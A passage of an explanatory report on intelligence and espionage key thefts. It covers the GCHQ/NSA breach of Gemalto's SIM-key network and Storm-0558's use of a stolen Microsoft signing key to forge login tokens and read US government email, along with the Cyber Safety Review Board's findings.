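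The Intercept also cites a 2009 NSA document, according to which the agency could process between 12 and 22 million keys per second. This figure measures computing speed, and the document did not include the number of keys the NSA had.

### What the documents show about Gemalto

The main evidence that GCHQ breached Gemalto's network is one entry on a GCHQ slide, *CNE access to core mobile networks*. The entry says that GCHQ "successfully implanted several machines" at Gemalto and adds, "believe we have their entire network". The slide also lists access to phone companies' authentication servers, which check SIM cards, as a way to obtain keys.

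None of the published documents includes a count of keys taken from Gemalto. The trials ended before April 2010, when GCHQ and the NSA formed a joint unit to target SIM makers. The Intercept describes a later operation, in 2011, to reach the central data stores at Gemalto's French headquarters. GCHQ also hoped to use the email of employees in Poland to get into the centres where Gemalto writes keys onto cards. The Intercept does not report whether GCHQ achieved either aim.

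### Gemalto's reply

The Associated Press reported in *Dutch SIM card maker investigating reported UK-US hack* (2015) that Gemalto at first said it could not confirm the hack and had known nothing about the operation. On 25 February, six days after the article, Gemalto (2015) published its conclusion that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened" but "could not have resulted in a massive theft" of keys.

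Gemalto described two sophisticated attacks that it had noticed at the time without knowing who was behind them. In June 2010, someone tried to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July, someone sent a phone company emails with malicious attachments from forged Gemalto addresses. Gemalto had also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who regularly dealt with customers. It said the intruders reached only its office networks, and that it had found no breach of the separate networks where it kept SIM keys. It had introduced secure transfers well before 2010 and made only rare exceptions.

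GCHQ's own report supports part of this defence, since it records that large SIM suppliers were by then encrypting their key files as standard. Gemalto also said that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali company that was the source of most of the keys in the trials. It had no card-writing centres in Japan, Colombia or Italy at the time, although GCHQ listed some there. That mistake is a reason to treat the "entire network" boast with some caution.

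GCHQ's program had found almost nothing from two Pakistani phone companies, and Gemalto also overstated this evidence by presenting it as confirmation that secure transfers defeated the interception. GCHQ had offered secure transfers as only one possible explanation, along with poor targeting, and it already had a store of keys from both companies.

### Objections to the six-day inquiry

Gemalto based its inquiry mainly on the leaked documents and past records from its own monitoring tools. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), Soghoian objected that asking a security team which attacks it had detected would not uncover the successful ones. Ronald Prins, a co-founder of Fox-IT, which investigated DigiNotar, said that nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex network in the time Gemalto took.

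The objections show that Gemalto could not know its key systems were untouched, not that anyone had broken into them. But access to the office network alone might have been useful to an intruder, because employees who dealt with customers were likely to know when a delivery was due and how to open the files, even if the keys were stored elsewhere.

Researchers also disputed Gemalto's claim that only 2G calls were at risk. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, said that a 3G or 4G key intercepted in transit "would be useless", according to Edge Davao's *Probe into SIM spy hack finds no massive privacy leak* (2015). Although Gemalto explained that a thief could not use such a key to connect to the network, an eavesdropper with an antenna does not need to connect.

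Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the claim flatly incorrect because no encryption remains secure once its keys are stolen. He said Gemalto might be relying on additional keys or secret algorithms, but doubted that these would stop GCHQ and the NSA. The standard 3G calculation also uses a second value chosen by the phone company, so a thief would need both that value and the card's key. However, phone companies often use the same value for many cards, so a thief might have to obtain it only once.

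GCHQ's report listed 3G keys as a future target, so the agency evidently thought they were worth having. They might even have been more valuable than 2G keys because, as Green pointed out, spies had other ways to break 2G encryption, while the newer systems were much harder to break without the keys.

Gemalto added that most 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. This short lifespan limits how long a stolen key remains useful for new calls, but it does not protect calls that someone has already recorded.

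### The official response

The Dutch interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, asked the country's intelligence service, the AIVD, to investigate. In a letter to parliament on 23 March 2015 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2015), he said he expected the investigation to take several months and had no reason so far to doubt Gemalto's statement about 3G and 4G. He also said the results would go through channels that protected the AIVD's secrets, so the apparent absence of public findings is weak evidence either way.

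The NSA declined to comment, and GCHQ said only that its work was lawful and properly supervised. Gemalto decided not to sue because its conclusions would be hard to prove in court. No one has proved that the agencies took keys from Gemalto's internal systems, or that any of the intercepted files were Gemalto's. The documents do not identify any call that the agencies decrypted with a stolen key.

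The report at one point reduced Gemalto's market value by half a billion dollars, though the shares partly recovered. Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards. The Dutch parliament's IT department offered to replace members' SIM cards, but Plasterk wrote in the AIVD's *Simkaarten Gemalto* (2015) that the AIVD had not advised this and that he saw no reason to recommend it. Replacing cards on a large scale would have meant giving every user a new one, much as RSA did with its fobs.

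### Secrets in transit

Gemalto said it generated and stored the keys on isolated networks. The finished cards kept their copies in chips designed to resist tampering. But the same keys could travel from the factory to the phone company as an ordinary file over the public internet. RSA's deliveries had a similar weakness, since it sent customers their seeds on discs that some left on their desks.

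GCHQ counted which kinds of organisation the email addresses in key-bearing messages belonged to:

| Type of organisation | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Makers of network hardware | 743 |
| Phone companies | 603 |
| General email providers, such as Gmail | 298 |
| SIM suppliers | 38 |
| Other or unknown | 37 |

These figures are counts of addresses, not keys, and some of the Gmail users may have worked for SIM suppliers. Even so, GCHQ had expected SIM suppliers to appear far more often, and suspected that their use of strong encryption was the reason they did not. Many of the messages it intercepted were about new customers, replacement cards and errors in phone companies' records. Staff were evidently still sending each other keys long after the original delivery, when the manufacturer could no longer protect the keys.

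A manufacturer also can't secure a delivery alone, because the customer must be able to decrypt the file. Gemalto said that some phone companies and suppliers had chosen not to use secure transfers in 2010. Even a secure delivery doesn't protect the customer's copy of the keys. The journalist Laura Poitras had earlier reported that Australia's signals intelligence agency stole about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian phone company.

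Encrypting the files made them harder to intercept but could draw attention to the people who handled them. GCHQ noticed a Gemalto employee in Thailand sending encrypted files. It did not claim to have read them, but noted that he would be "a good place to start" if it wanted to expand its operations against the company.

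## How Microsoft's stolen signing key opened government mailboxes in 2023

In 2023 Storm-0558, a China-based group, had a stolen Microsoft signing key that could open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft runs for companies and governments. The group used the key for at least six weeks to read the email of American officials who dealt with China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Neither Microsoft nor the Board, a panel of US officials and private security specialists, could establish how the group got the key.

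### How a cloud service checks a login token

Microsoft runs two systems for confirming who its users are. One handles personal accounts, such as those for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Xbox. The other, then called Azure Active Directory and now called Entra, handles accounts for the staff of organisations. Each system has its own signing keys, which Microsoft meant to work only for that system's accounts.

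When an employee opens their work email in a browser, the mail service sends the browser to the login system for organisations. That system checks the password, and a second proof of identity if the employer requires one. It then writes a login token, a short text containing the user's name, the issuing system, the intended service and the expiry time. It adds the signing key's identifier, signs the text and returns it to the browser, which passes it to the mail service.

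Access then depends on how thoroughly the mail service checks the login token. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, explains the checks. The service downloads a list of trusted public keys from a web address that Microsoft maintains. It looks up the key that the token names, uses it to check the signature, and makes sure the token is meant for this service. It should then compare the issuer named in the token with the issuer listed for that key. If a consumer key has signed a token for a government employee's work account, the issuers won't match and the service should refuse the token.

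That last comparison is Microsoft's own addition to the standard procedure. Microsoft left it to the developers of each application to carry it out.

### An old key and a missing check

Microsoft made the stolen key in 2016 for personal accounts. Wiz found its certificate in archived copies of the public list, with an expiry date of 4 April 2021. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but still had not done so in 2023. Its systems no longer signed anything with the key, but the public half was still on the list. Services that relied on the list therefore kept accepting signatures made with the key, so they cannot have been enforcing its expiry date.

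By itself, an old consumer key would have opened only personal mailboxes. A second fault, explained in Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), let it open work email too. Because customers wanted applications that would accept both personal and work accounts, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both at one web address in September 2018. It updated its instructions to tell developers which keys to accept for which accounts. It also offered them a library of ready-made code that checked whether a signature was mathematically correct, but not whether the key was the right type for the account.

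In 2022 Microsoft's mail systems switched to the shared address. Their developers assumed the library did all the necessary checks and added none of their own. From then on, Exchange Online would accept a request for an employee's work email if a consumer key had signed it.

Nobody knows when the group took the key, or when it discovered the missing check. Microsoft suggested to the Board that the group could have found the missing check by trial and error. Microsoft suspects that the theft happened in 2021. If so, the key could open only personal mailboxes at the time, and a software change in 2022 let it open government mailboxes too.

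### One forged login from start to finish

Suppose a thief with the key wants to read the mail of an official whose department uses Exchange Online. The thief writes a login token that gives the official's email address, names the department's identity system as the issuer, and sets a convenient expiry time, then signs it with the stolen private key. The thief does this on their own computer, so Microsoft has no record of issuing the token. The thief needs no password or second proof of identity, because the token takes the place of both.

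The thief sends the login token to Outlook Web Access, the part of the service that lets people read their email in a browser. In early 2023 the checks would have gone like this:

| Check | Result for the forged login token |
|---|---|
| Is the key on Microsoft's list? | Yes, the 2016 key is still there |
| Does the signature match? | Yes, the thief has the real private key |
| Is the login token for this service, and still in date? | Yes, the thief filled in those details |
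| Is this key allowed to sign for a work account? | No, but the mail system does not check |

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes what the group did once it was past these checks. The group used Outlook Web Access to exchange a login token for one that gave access to the mail itself, then ran scripts that downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations. A further design flaw let the group present a login token from an earlier exchange to get a fresh one, so it did not have to forge a new one each time.

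The official would have noticed nothing. The thief had not guessed a password, infected a laptop or sent a phishing email.

### How far the key could reach

The Board concluded that the key and the missing check together gave the group full access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". Gharun Lacy, who led the State Department's response, made a broader claim to Service to America Medals, a programme that honours US civil servants: "Any user of a Microsoft cloud product was exposed." He said the platform had more than 300 million users.

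Spies had forged login tokens before, but with keys that gave access to much less. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed an update containing the intruders' malware. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. At some of the organisations they chose to pursue, the intruders took over the server that signed login tokens and copied its private key. They could then forge a token for any employee and read the organisation's email in Microsoft's cloud, because the organisation had told Microsoft to trust that server. But each key worked only for the organisation that owned it, so the intruders had to break into every victim's network first, which Storm-0558 did not have to do.

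Ten days after Microsoft disclosed the theft, Wiz argued that the key could open more than email. Its researchers compared archived copies of Microsoft's key lists and found that one key had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023. That key's fingerprint (a short code that identifies a certificate) matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The researchers then used Microsoft's documentation to identify which applications relied on the lists that had included the key.

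According to Wiz, the group could have impersonated people with personal accounts in Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, and on outside websites that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button. Work accounts were also at risk in any application that accepted both kinds of account and, like Exchange Online, did not compare issuers. Wiz thought many developers had probably skipped that check. Applications that served a single organisation or used an older version of the login procedure were safe. Lacy's "any user" is therefore accurate for Exchange Online but a little too broad for the cloud as a whole.

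Microsoft replied that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" and said it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that many of the claims were speculative.

The two companies were mostly answering different questions. Wiz said what the key could have opened, and the Board later agreed that it would have worked on other applications, both Microsoft's and those of outside firms. Microsoft was talking about what the group had done. It told the Board that its logs and its tracking of the group gave it confidence that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online. (Its public accounts also include Outlook.com, the consumer mail service.)

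Microsoft's confidence is easier to accept for its own services than for other companies' applications. As Wiz pointed out, a thief who forges a login token offline leaves no trace in the records Microsoft gives customers. Any evidence would be in each application's own logs, and most of those don't record which key signed a token. So if the group had used the key on an outside firm's website, both the firm and Microsoft might have been unable to tell. Nobody has found any sign that it did, and its known targets suggest that it wanted particular people's email and had already found a way to get it.

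### Whose email the group read

The group got into accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft first estimated that about 25 organisations were affected. The American victims included the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. The breach also affected four foreign government bodies, four educational institutions and three private-sector organisations outside the United States. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States, and some belonged to former government officials.

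The best-known victims were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China R. Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, a Republican member of the House's Taiwan caucus. The group also accessed the mailbox of Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia.

The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Lyngaas reported this in *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*, citing a Senate staffer who had attended a briefing. The staffer said the emails included travel plans and came from ten accounts, nine of which belonged to people working on East Asia and the Pacific. The Board's figures add up to 13 accounts: six the department had identified by 19 June, six more it identified from 21 to 24 June, and one that investigators later found on a server the group had rented. The briefing may have counted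 only accounts the group had taken email from. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breach Exposed 60,000 State Department Emails*, the group also obtained a list of all the department's email accounts. Such a list would help in choosing the next targets.

US officials said none of the systems or stolen data were classified (Fortune, 2023), but the emails could still have been valuable. Some of the mailboxes belonged to staff preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's planned visit to Beijing in mid-June. A government that could read their emails might learn what the Americans planned to raise and where they disagreed among themselves. No public account describes what the emails contained or how anyone used them.

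The group opened a few hundred mailboxes, although its key could have opened hundreds of millions. Microsoft believes the group held back because each additional mailbox would have raised the risk of detection. The Board thought the group had also prioritized the most valuable and urgent targets.

Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that Storm-0558 was based in China. The group worked mainly on weekdays from 8am to 5pm Chinese time. Taiwan, Singapore and Perth share that time zone, so the choice of victims is better evidence than the hours. The Board went further and described the group as affiliated with the Chinese government, citing several unnamed sources. China dismissed the accusation as "disinformation" (The New York Sun's *Communist China Deflects Accusations of Hacking Emails of Commerce Secretary* (2023)).

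### How "Big Yellow Taxi" caught the intrusion

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June, its security staff noticed unusual activity in its mail systems. The next day, a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts.

The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a program opens an item in a mailbox, along with the program's identifier. The staff had studied unusual access to the department's mailboxes for about three years. They knew which programs normally opened email there and wrote rules to flag any others. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint warning from CISA and the FBI to other organisations, explains that the identifier in the flagged entries belonged to a program that did not normally open email at the department.

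The activity behind the alerts could have been legitimate, and the rule that triggered them had raised false alarms before. The department rated the matter as moderate but investigated anyway, and reported it to Microsoft on Friday 16 June, just before a holiday weekend. By Monday it had confirmed that somebody had broken into six accounts.

Most of the other victims could not have done the same, because Microsoft provided the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, which few if any of them had. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA later imitated the group's method, except for the forged login token, which required the stolen key. It concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log.

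Paying for the log would not have been enough either, because it is enormous and the Board heard that few organisations examined it closely. A smaller organisation with the same licence might have had every entry it needed and never looked at them.

Microsoft's investigators at first wrongly assumed that the group had infected the officials' devices and stolen genuine login tokens from them, which is a far more common method. Acting on Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, because it suspected iPhones and iPads in particular.

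Microsoft's investigators changed their minds when they compared the group's activity with their own records. They found no record of the work-account system issuing the login tokens the group was using. They then suspected that the group had stolen a signing key for work accounts. On 26 June they found that it was using a consumer key, which should not have worked on those mailboxes. Microsoft gave the incident its highest level of urgency the next day.

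### Why Commerce and British victims could not look back

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was also a victim. The department did not have the premium licence required for detailed logging, so Microsoft had never collected those logs for it. Microsoft then switched the logging on but could not supply the earlier entries.

The Commerce Department therefore had to rely on what Microsoft could learn from its internal monitoring. Microsoft first reported that the group had entered Commerce's mail on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Commerce asked for the internal logs so it could assess the damage itself, including to its subordinate bureaus, but received only parts of them and a list of internet addresses to search for. These were not enough for a complete assessment.

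British victims didn't have the detailed logs either, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft at first told the NCSC about three affected accounts and later found more. In July it notified 63 prominent people in Britain that the group had targeted or broken into their accounts. According to the Board, the group took an unknown number of emails from British organisations.

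Microsoft dates the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. When the State Department reported the problem on 16 June, Microsoft would already have been deleting logs from before mid-May.

Microsoft warned victims by email, text message and pop-up notice, but some told the FBI that they had ignored the warnings as probable spam. Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he went directly to the site and changed it there, though this could not have kept out someone with a forged login token. A month later, the FBI told him that somebody had broken into his account. The FBI eventually decided to make sure that the government contacted every account holder it could identify.

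### How Microsoft shut the key off

The Board and Microsoft give different dates for when the key stopped working. The Board's timeline lists Microsoft invalidating the key on 24 June, although elsewhere its report says Microsoft discovered only on 26 June that the group was using the key. The Board cites Microsoft's July analysis for the 24 June date, but that analysis lists no countermeasure before 26 June.

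| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the key | The Board |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the group is forging login tokens with the key | The Board |
| 26 June | Outlook Web Access stops renewing login tokens in the way the group had exploited | Microsoft |
| 27 June | Outlook Web Access stops accepting login tokens signed with the key | Microsoft |
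| 27 June | An archived copy of the public list still includes the key | Wiz |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key | Microsoft |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for all affected personal accounts | Microsoft |

Microsoft's order of events is more plausible, since a company is unlikely to cancel a key before it suspects that the key is being misused. The archived list also supports it, though Microsoft could have blocked the key internally before removing it from the list. Microsoft's records of the servers that the group used to submit its login tokens support it too. One server first appeared on 24 June and was still running on 25 June, but none appears in the records for 26 or 27 June. Microsoft may have taken some partial step on 24 June that neither document describes.

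The group set up four new servers of this kind on 28 and 29 June, after losing access to work email. All four were gone by 4 July, the day after Microsoft blocked the key for personal accounts. The group may therefore have had access to some personal mailboxes for about a week longer than to the government ones.

After the first blocks, Microsoft saw the group switch almost immediately to phishing to try to get back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft inferred that the group had no other working key, but still replaced its other signing keys for both personal and work accounts. Customers did not have to change anything in Exchange Online, and Microsoft had no devices to replace, unlike RSA with its fobs. However, Wiz warned that outside applications that had saved a copy of the key list would keep accepting the stolen key until they downloaded a new list. A thief who had already entered such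 an application might also have created another way in that would still work after the key was cancelled.

After Microsoft disabled the stolen key, the group kept trying to forge login tokens with it, and the failed attempts helped Microsoft establish which accounts the group was after. Forged tokens are usually hard to pick out because the same key has also signed many genuine ones. But Microsoft's systems were not using the 2016 key to sign anything, so any new signature made with it had to come from the thieves. Microsoft also obtained the program the group used to sign the tokens.

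Investigators could search the older logs in much the same way. According to Microsoft, none of its systems sign login tokens for work accounts with a consumer key, so every such token in its records was a forgery. Microsoft therefore believes it has an exact count of the people the group targeted, at least for the period its logs cover. If the group had instead stolen a current key for work accounts, its forgeries would have been signed with the same key as millions of legitimate logins, and Microsoft would have had to compare each token with its records of those it had issued.

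## What the Cyber Safety Review Board found at Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Exchange Online intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed decisions Microsoft had made over several years about its signing keys and login systems. The US Department of Homeland Security published the Board's report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024).

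### What the Board was and what it could not do

President Biden created the Board by executive order in 2021 to study serious cyber incidents, much as air-accident investigators study crashes. Its members were senior security officials from agencies such as the NSA, the FBI and CISA, and specialists from private companies who served in a personal capacity. The Microsoft review was its third, after reviews of a flaw in the widely used software Log4j and of the extortion gang Lapsus$.

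The Board had no subpoena power, according to CISA's FAQ *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). It depended on companies to hand over evidence voluntarily, and nobody had to follow its recommendations. The Biden administration backed a bill that would have given it limited subpoena power, which only its government members could vote to use.

In January 2024, while the Microsoft review was under way, experts told a Senate committee that the Board lacked the authority and independence to do its job, CyberScoop reported. One of them, Wheeler (2024), asked for a full-time body with subpoena power and more than five staff. The next month, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that only a body protected from both market pressure and changes of government could take a long-term view. The Board had neither protection. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all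 its members within days of President Trump's return to office in January 2025, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

For the Microsoft review, the Board took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft; its competitors Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM; the State and Commerce departments; the British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies; and Wiz. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers from November 2023, and the Board's leaders believed it had answered every question as well as it could.

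### How a key from 2016 stayed valid until 2023

Microsoft designed its login system for personal accounts more than 20 years ago. Staff replaced its signing keys by hand and infrequently. Microsoft later automated key rotation in the newer system for work accounts and meant to do the same for personal accounts, but had not done so by the time of the intrusion.

After a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to the manual rotation process, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. There was some reason for caution. Services reject genuine logins if they drop an old key too early or receive a new one too late, and when a single key covers every personal account, this can lock out many people at once. But stopping rotation left the old keys valid indefinitely, and Microsoft had no automatic system to warn the responsible teams that a key was getting old. The stolen key was about seven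 years old when Storm-0558 used it, more than twice the longest life that the NIST draft suggests.

The Board gives two reasons why Microsoft did not retire the key in March 2021 as planned. In one passage it cites unforeseen difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems, and in another it cites the outage. Both may refer to the same problem.

### The search for an explanation

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft and assigned teams to investigate them. One was that an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it, and another was that the thieves had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. Each team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months after the discovery, no team had established how the group got the key. Microsoft had found no sign of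 a break-in at the signing system and no evidence of a malicious insider.

Microsoft's preferred explanation starts with an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already broken into an Affirmed engineer's device because of that person's expertise. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, which let the compromised device connect to its network. The group captured a login token and reused it to pose as the engineer. Between April and August 2021 it had access to Microsoft's corporate network, where it looked for documents about how Microsoft manages its cloud and confirms users' identities.

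Storm-0558's interests in 2021 fit the later theft well, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. It links them mainly because it knows of no other time the group was in its network. That reasoning depends on Microsoft having noticed any other intrusions, but it learned of the 2023 intrusion only when a customer reported it.

### The crash dump that Microsoft never found

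On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an account of how the key had probably leaked. When a program crashes, the computer can save a crash dump, a copy of what the program held in memory, to help engineers find the cause. According to Microsoft, the system that signed login tokens for personal accounts crashed in April 2021. The software should have removed the key from the dump but did not because of a race condition, a fault that occurs only when operations happen in a particular order.

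Microsoft's scanning tools then missed the key, and staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging area on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account that had access to that area. Microsoft had not kept logs that would show whether the group took the dump, but it called this "the most probable mechanism" by which the group got the key. Three times in its account of the theft, Microsoft said it had corrected the fault it was describing. A customer could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause of the theft.

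Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that the post was wrong. Nobody had found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition could affect whether a dump left the secure network, but not whether the dump contained the key. The post had also described moving dumps out of that network as consistent with standard practice, when Microsoft meant only that its rules had not forbidden it. The theory was therefore only a series of things that could have happened. A commentary in Lawfare, a website on national security law, downgraded it from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

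Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate but it had not decided whether to issue a correction. It had also told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose confidential legal advice. It added a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

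In its correction, Microsoft kept its "leading hypothesis" that mistakes had let the key out of the secure environment and that the group had reached it in a debugging area through the engineer's account. But the Board reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more likely than other explanations. Both statements can be true if the key left in some other file, but Microsoft has not identified one.

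Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the delay before a House committee in June 2024. According to the transcript in *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Shortfalls* (Miller, 2024), he said his staff had told him that the theory had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone "useful or actionable information". He later conceded that Microsoft should have updated the post again. The concession is more convincing than the defence, because customers deciding whether to trust Microsoft with sensitive email would want to know whether it had found the cause.

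### Why an unexplained theft is worse

The Board considered the loss of a signing key by unknown means "far more significant" than an ordinary loss because a company that doesn't know how a thief got a key can't be sure that a replacement is any safer. If it does know, it can close the route, work out how long it was open, and list what else the thief could have reached. The Board's chair, Robert Silvers, made the same argument in the podcast interview *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024).

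In 2023, Microsoft issued its replacement keys from its work-account systems, which it considered safer. That should help if the weakness was in the older consumer system, but much less if an insider took the key or the thieves came in through something both systems shared.

Microsoft also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys or sensitive data. The group's switch to phishing suggests that it had no second key to the same mailboxes, but it may still have had keys to other systems.

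### What would have prevented the intrusion

The Board based its verdict of "preventable" on several things Microsoft could have done differently. Nobody knows how the attackers got the key, so nobody can show that any of these would have prevented the theft. The verdict is therefore best understood as applying to the email intrusion that followed.

Rotation is its strongest example. If Microsoft had retired the key before the software change of 2022, the group could not have used it to open government mailboxes, even if it had already stolen the key. Retiring the key in March 2021, as planned, might even have prevented the theft. The signing system would probably no longer have been using the key when it crashed that April, so if the crash-dump theory is right, the dump might not have contained it. Rotation gives less protection against a thief with lasting access to the signing system,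 who can steal the next key too.

An alert about old keys would have been less certain to help. In 2021, the responsible staff presumably already knew the key was old, because Microsoft had set a retirement date for it and had deliberately stopped rotation. An alert might have been more useful in 2022 or 2023, when they may have forgotten.

If Exchange Online had rejected tokens signed with consumer keys for work accounts, the group could not have used this key to read email at the State and Commerce departments. It could still have read personal mailboxes, including some belonging to senior officials.

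The Board also says that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion by checking for login tokens that its own software would not have produced. Microsoft's investigators made a similar check in June 2023, after the State Department's report. An automatic check might have alerted Microsoft weeks earlier, unless the forged tokens were good enough to pass it.

| What Microsoft could have done | Effect on the theft | Effect on the 2023 intrusion |
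|---|---|---|
| Retired the key on schedule | Might have prevented it, if the key escaped in the April 2021 crash | The key would not have worked |
| Sent alerts about old keys | None by itself | Prevented only if staff had acted on the alerts |
| Rejected consumer keys for work email | None | Limited to personal accounts |
| Checked for login tokens its software would not produce | None | Blocked or revealed, unless the forgeries passed |
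| Found the compromised device before connecting it | Prevented, if the group got the key through that device | Prevented on the same condition |
| Kept full logs of access to the key | Might have revealed it | Easier to explain afterwards |

There is a strong case that the intrusion was preventable, because either retiring the key on time or including the missing check would have stopped the intruders from using the key to get into government mailboxes. This judgment relies little on hindsight, since Microsoft had planned to retire the key and had told developers which keys to accept for which accounts.

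The Board also called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It contrasted the company's recent decisions with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features. It also cited an intrusion disclosed in January 2024, in which a group that the US government attributes to Russia's SVR got into Microsoft's corporate email and later its source code. The Board had not investigated that intrusion, so the case adds little to an explanation of the key theft. The halt to key rotation is better evidence of the company's priorities, because Microsoft responded to an outage by giving up a security measure for about two years without finishing its automated replacement.

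### What other cloud companies changed after Operation Aurora

The Board also judged Microsoft against what its competitors had done since Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which intruders from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. At Google, they stole intellectual property and got into some Gmail accounts. Google told the Board that the group believed to be responsible wanted to find the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies (small files that keep a browser logged in). Cloud companies therefore had more than a decade's warning that spies wanted this kind of key.

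The connection between Aurora and Storm-0558 is less clear. Google linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and the RSA theft. Later in its report, the Board treats all three operations as the work of the same group, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The warning to cloud companies did not depend on this connection, since any capable spy agency might want the same keys.

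After Aurora, Google rebuilt its login system to rely as much as possible on recorded login tokens. It gives each of these tokens a unique identifier and records it in a database, so a service that receives the token can check both the signature and the database entry. Storm-0558's forgeries would have passed the signature check but failed the database check, because Google would have had no record of issuing them. To pass both, a thief with the signing key would also need to tamper with the database.

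According to the Board, this method does not work for outside companies' applications that rely on a cloud provider to confirm users' identities. Wiz was most worried about these applications in 2023. Where Google still uses login tokens that a service checks by signature alone, it has shortened how long they stay valid. It also rotates keys automatically wherever it can, so a thief has less time to find and use one.

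Amazon's cloud gives each user or role its own secret. The user's software derives a signing key from that secret and signs every request separately, so there is no general-purpose login token to steal. An eavesdropper who copies a signed request to read one file can use it only for that same action, not to read another file or a whole mailbox. However, Amazon must also hold the secrets to check the signatures, so an intruder who reached its store of them could still affect many customers at once. RSA's stored seeds created the same kind of risk.

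Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair and to sign every request with the private key. A stolen private key therefore exposes only one customer. Oracle needs only the public key to check a signature, so this design does not require it to hold a private key that works for every customer.

Google's system is the fairest comparison with Microsoft's, because Google also runs email for hundreds of millions of people who log in through a browser. The methods the Board describes at Amazon and Oracle are used mainly by programs sending instructions to a cloud service. They show that a provider can avoid a single all-powerful key, but not that Microsoft could easily have adopted the same design for Outlook.

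### The controls the Board recommended

The Board made 25 recommendations. One lists eight controls for login systems, each already in use at one or more major cloud companies. Besides recorded login tokens, the list includes automatic key rotation, perhaps monthly, and separate keys for separate customers. Another control is for every service to use the same code to check login tokens. Microsoft's services used several libraries, which made the missing check harder to fix quickly.

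Another control is to bind each login token to one request or network session. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, whereas a bound one fails if a thief copies it and uses it elsewhere. Binding might have stopped Storm-0558 from reusing the engineer's token in 2021. It would have been less effective against the forgeries of 2023, because a thief with the signing key might be able to forge the binding too. But it would have saved investigators from spending days on the theory that the group had copied genuine tokens from officials' devices.

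The control most likely to prevent a theft is isolated key storage, in an HSM where possible. Microsoft's crash-dump theory depends on the signing program having had the key in its memory. An HSM would have kept the key out of that memory, so a crash dump could not have contained it. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not handle the number of logins at a very large cloud company, and asked such companies to follow the same principle by other means. Isolated storage would not prevent the kind of misuse Adobe suffered in 2012.

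The Board also suggested hiding a detail in how genuine login tokens are built, so that a provider can spot forgeries that lack it. It acknowledged that a careful thief might notice and copy the detail, and recommended the method only as an extra way to detect forgeries.

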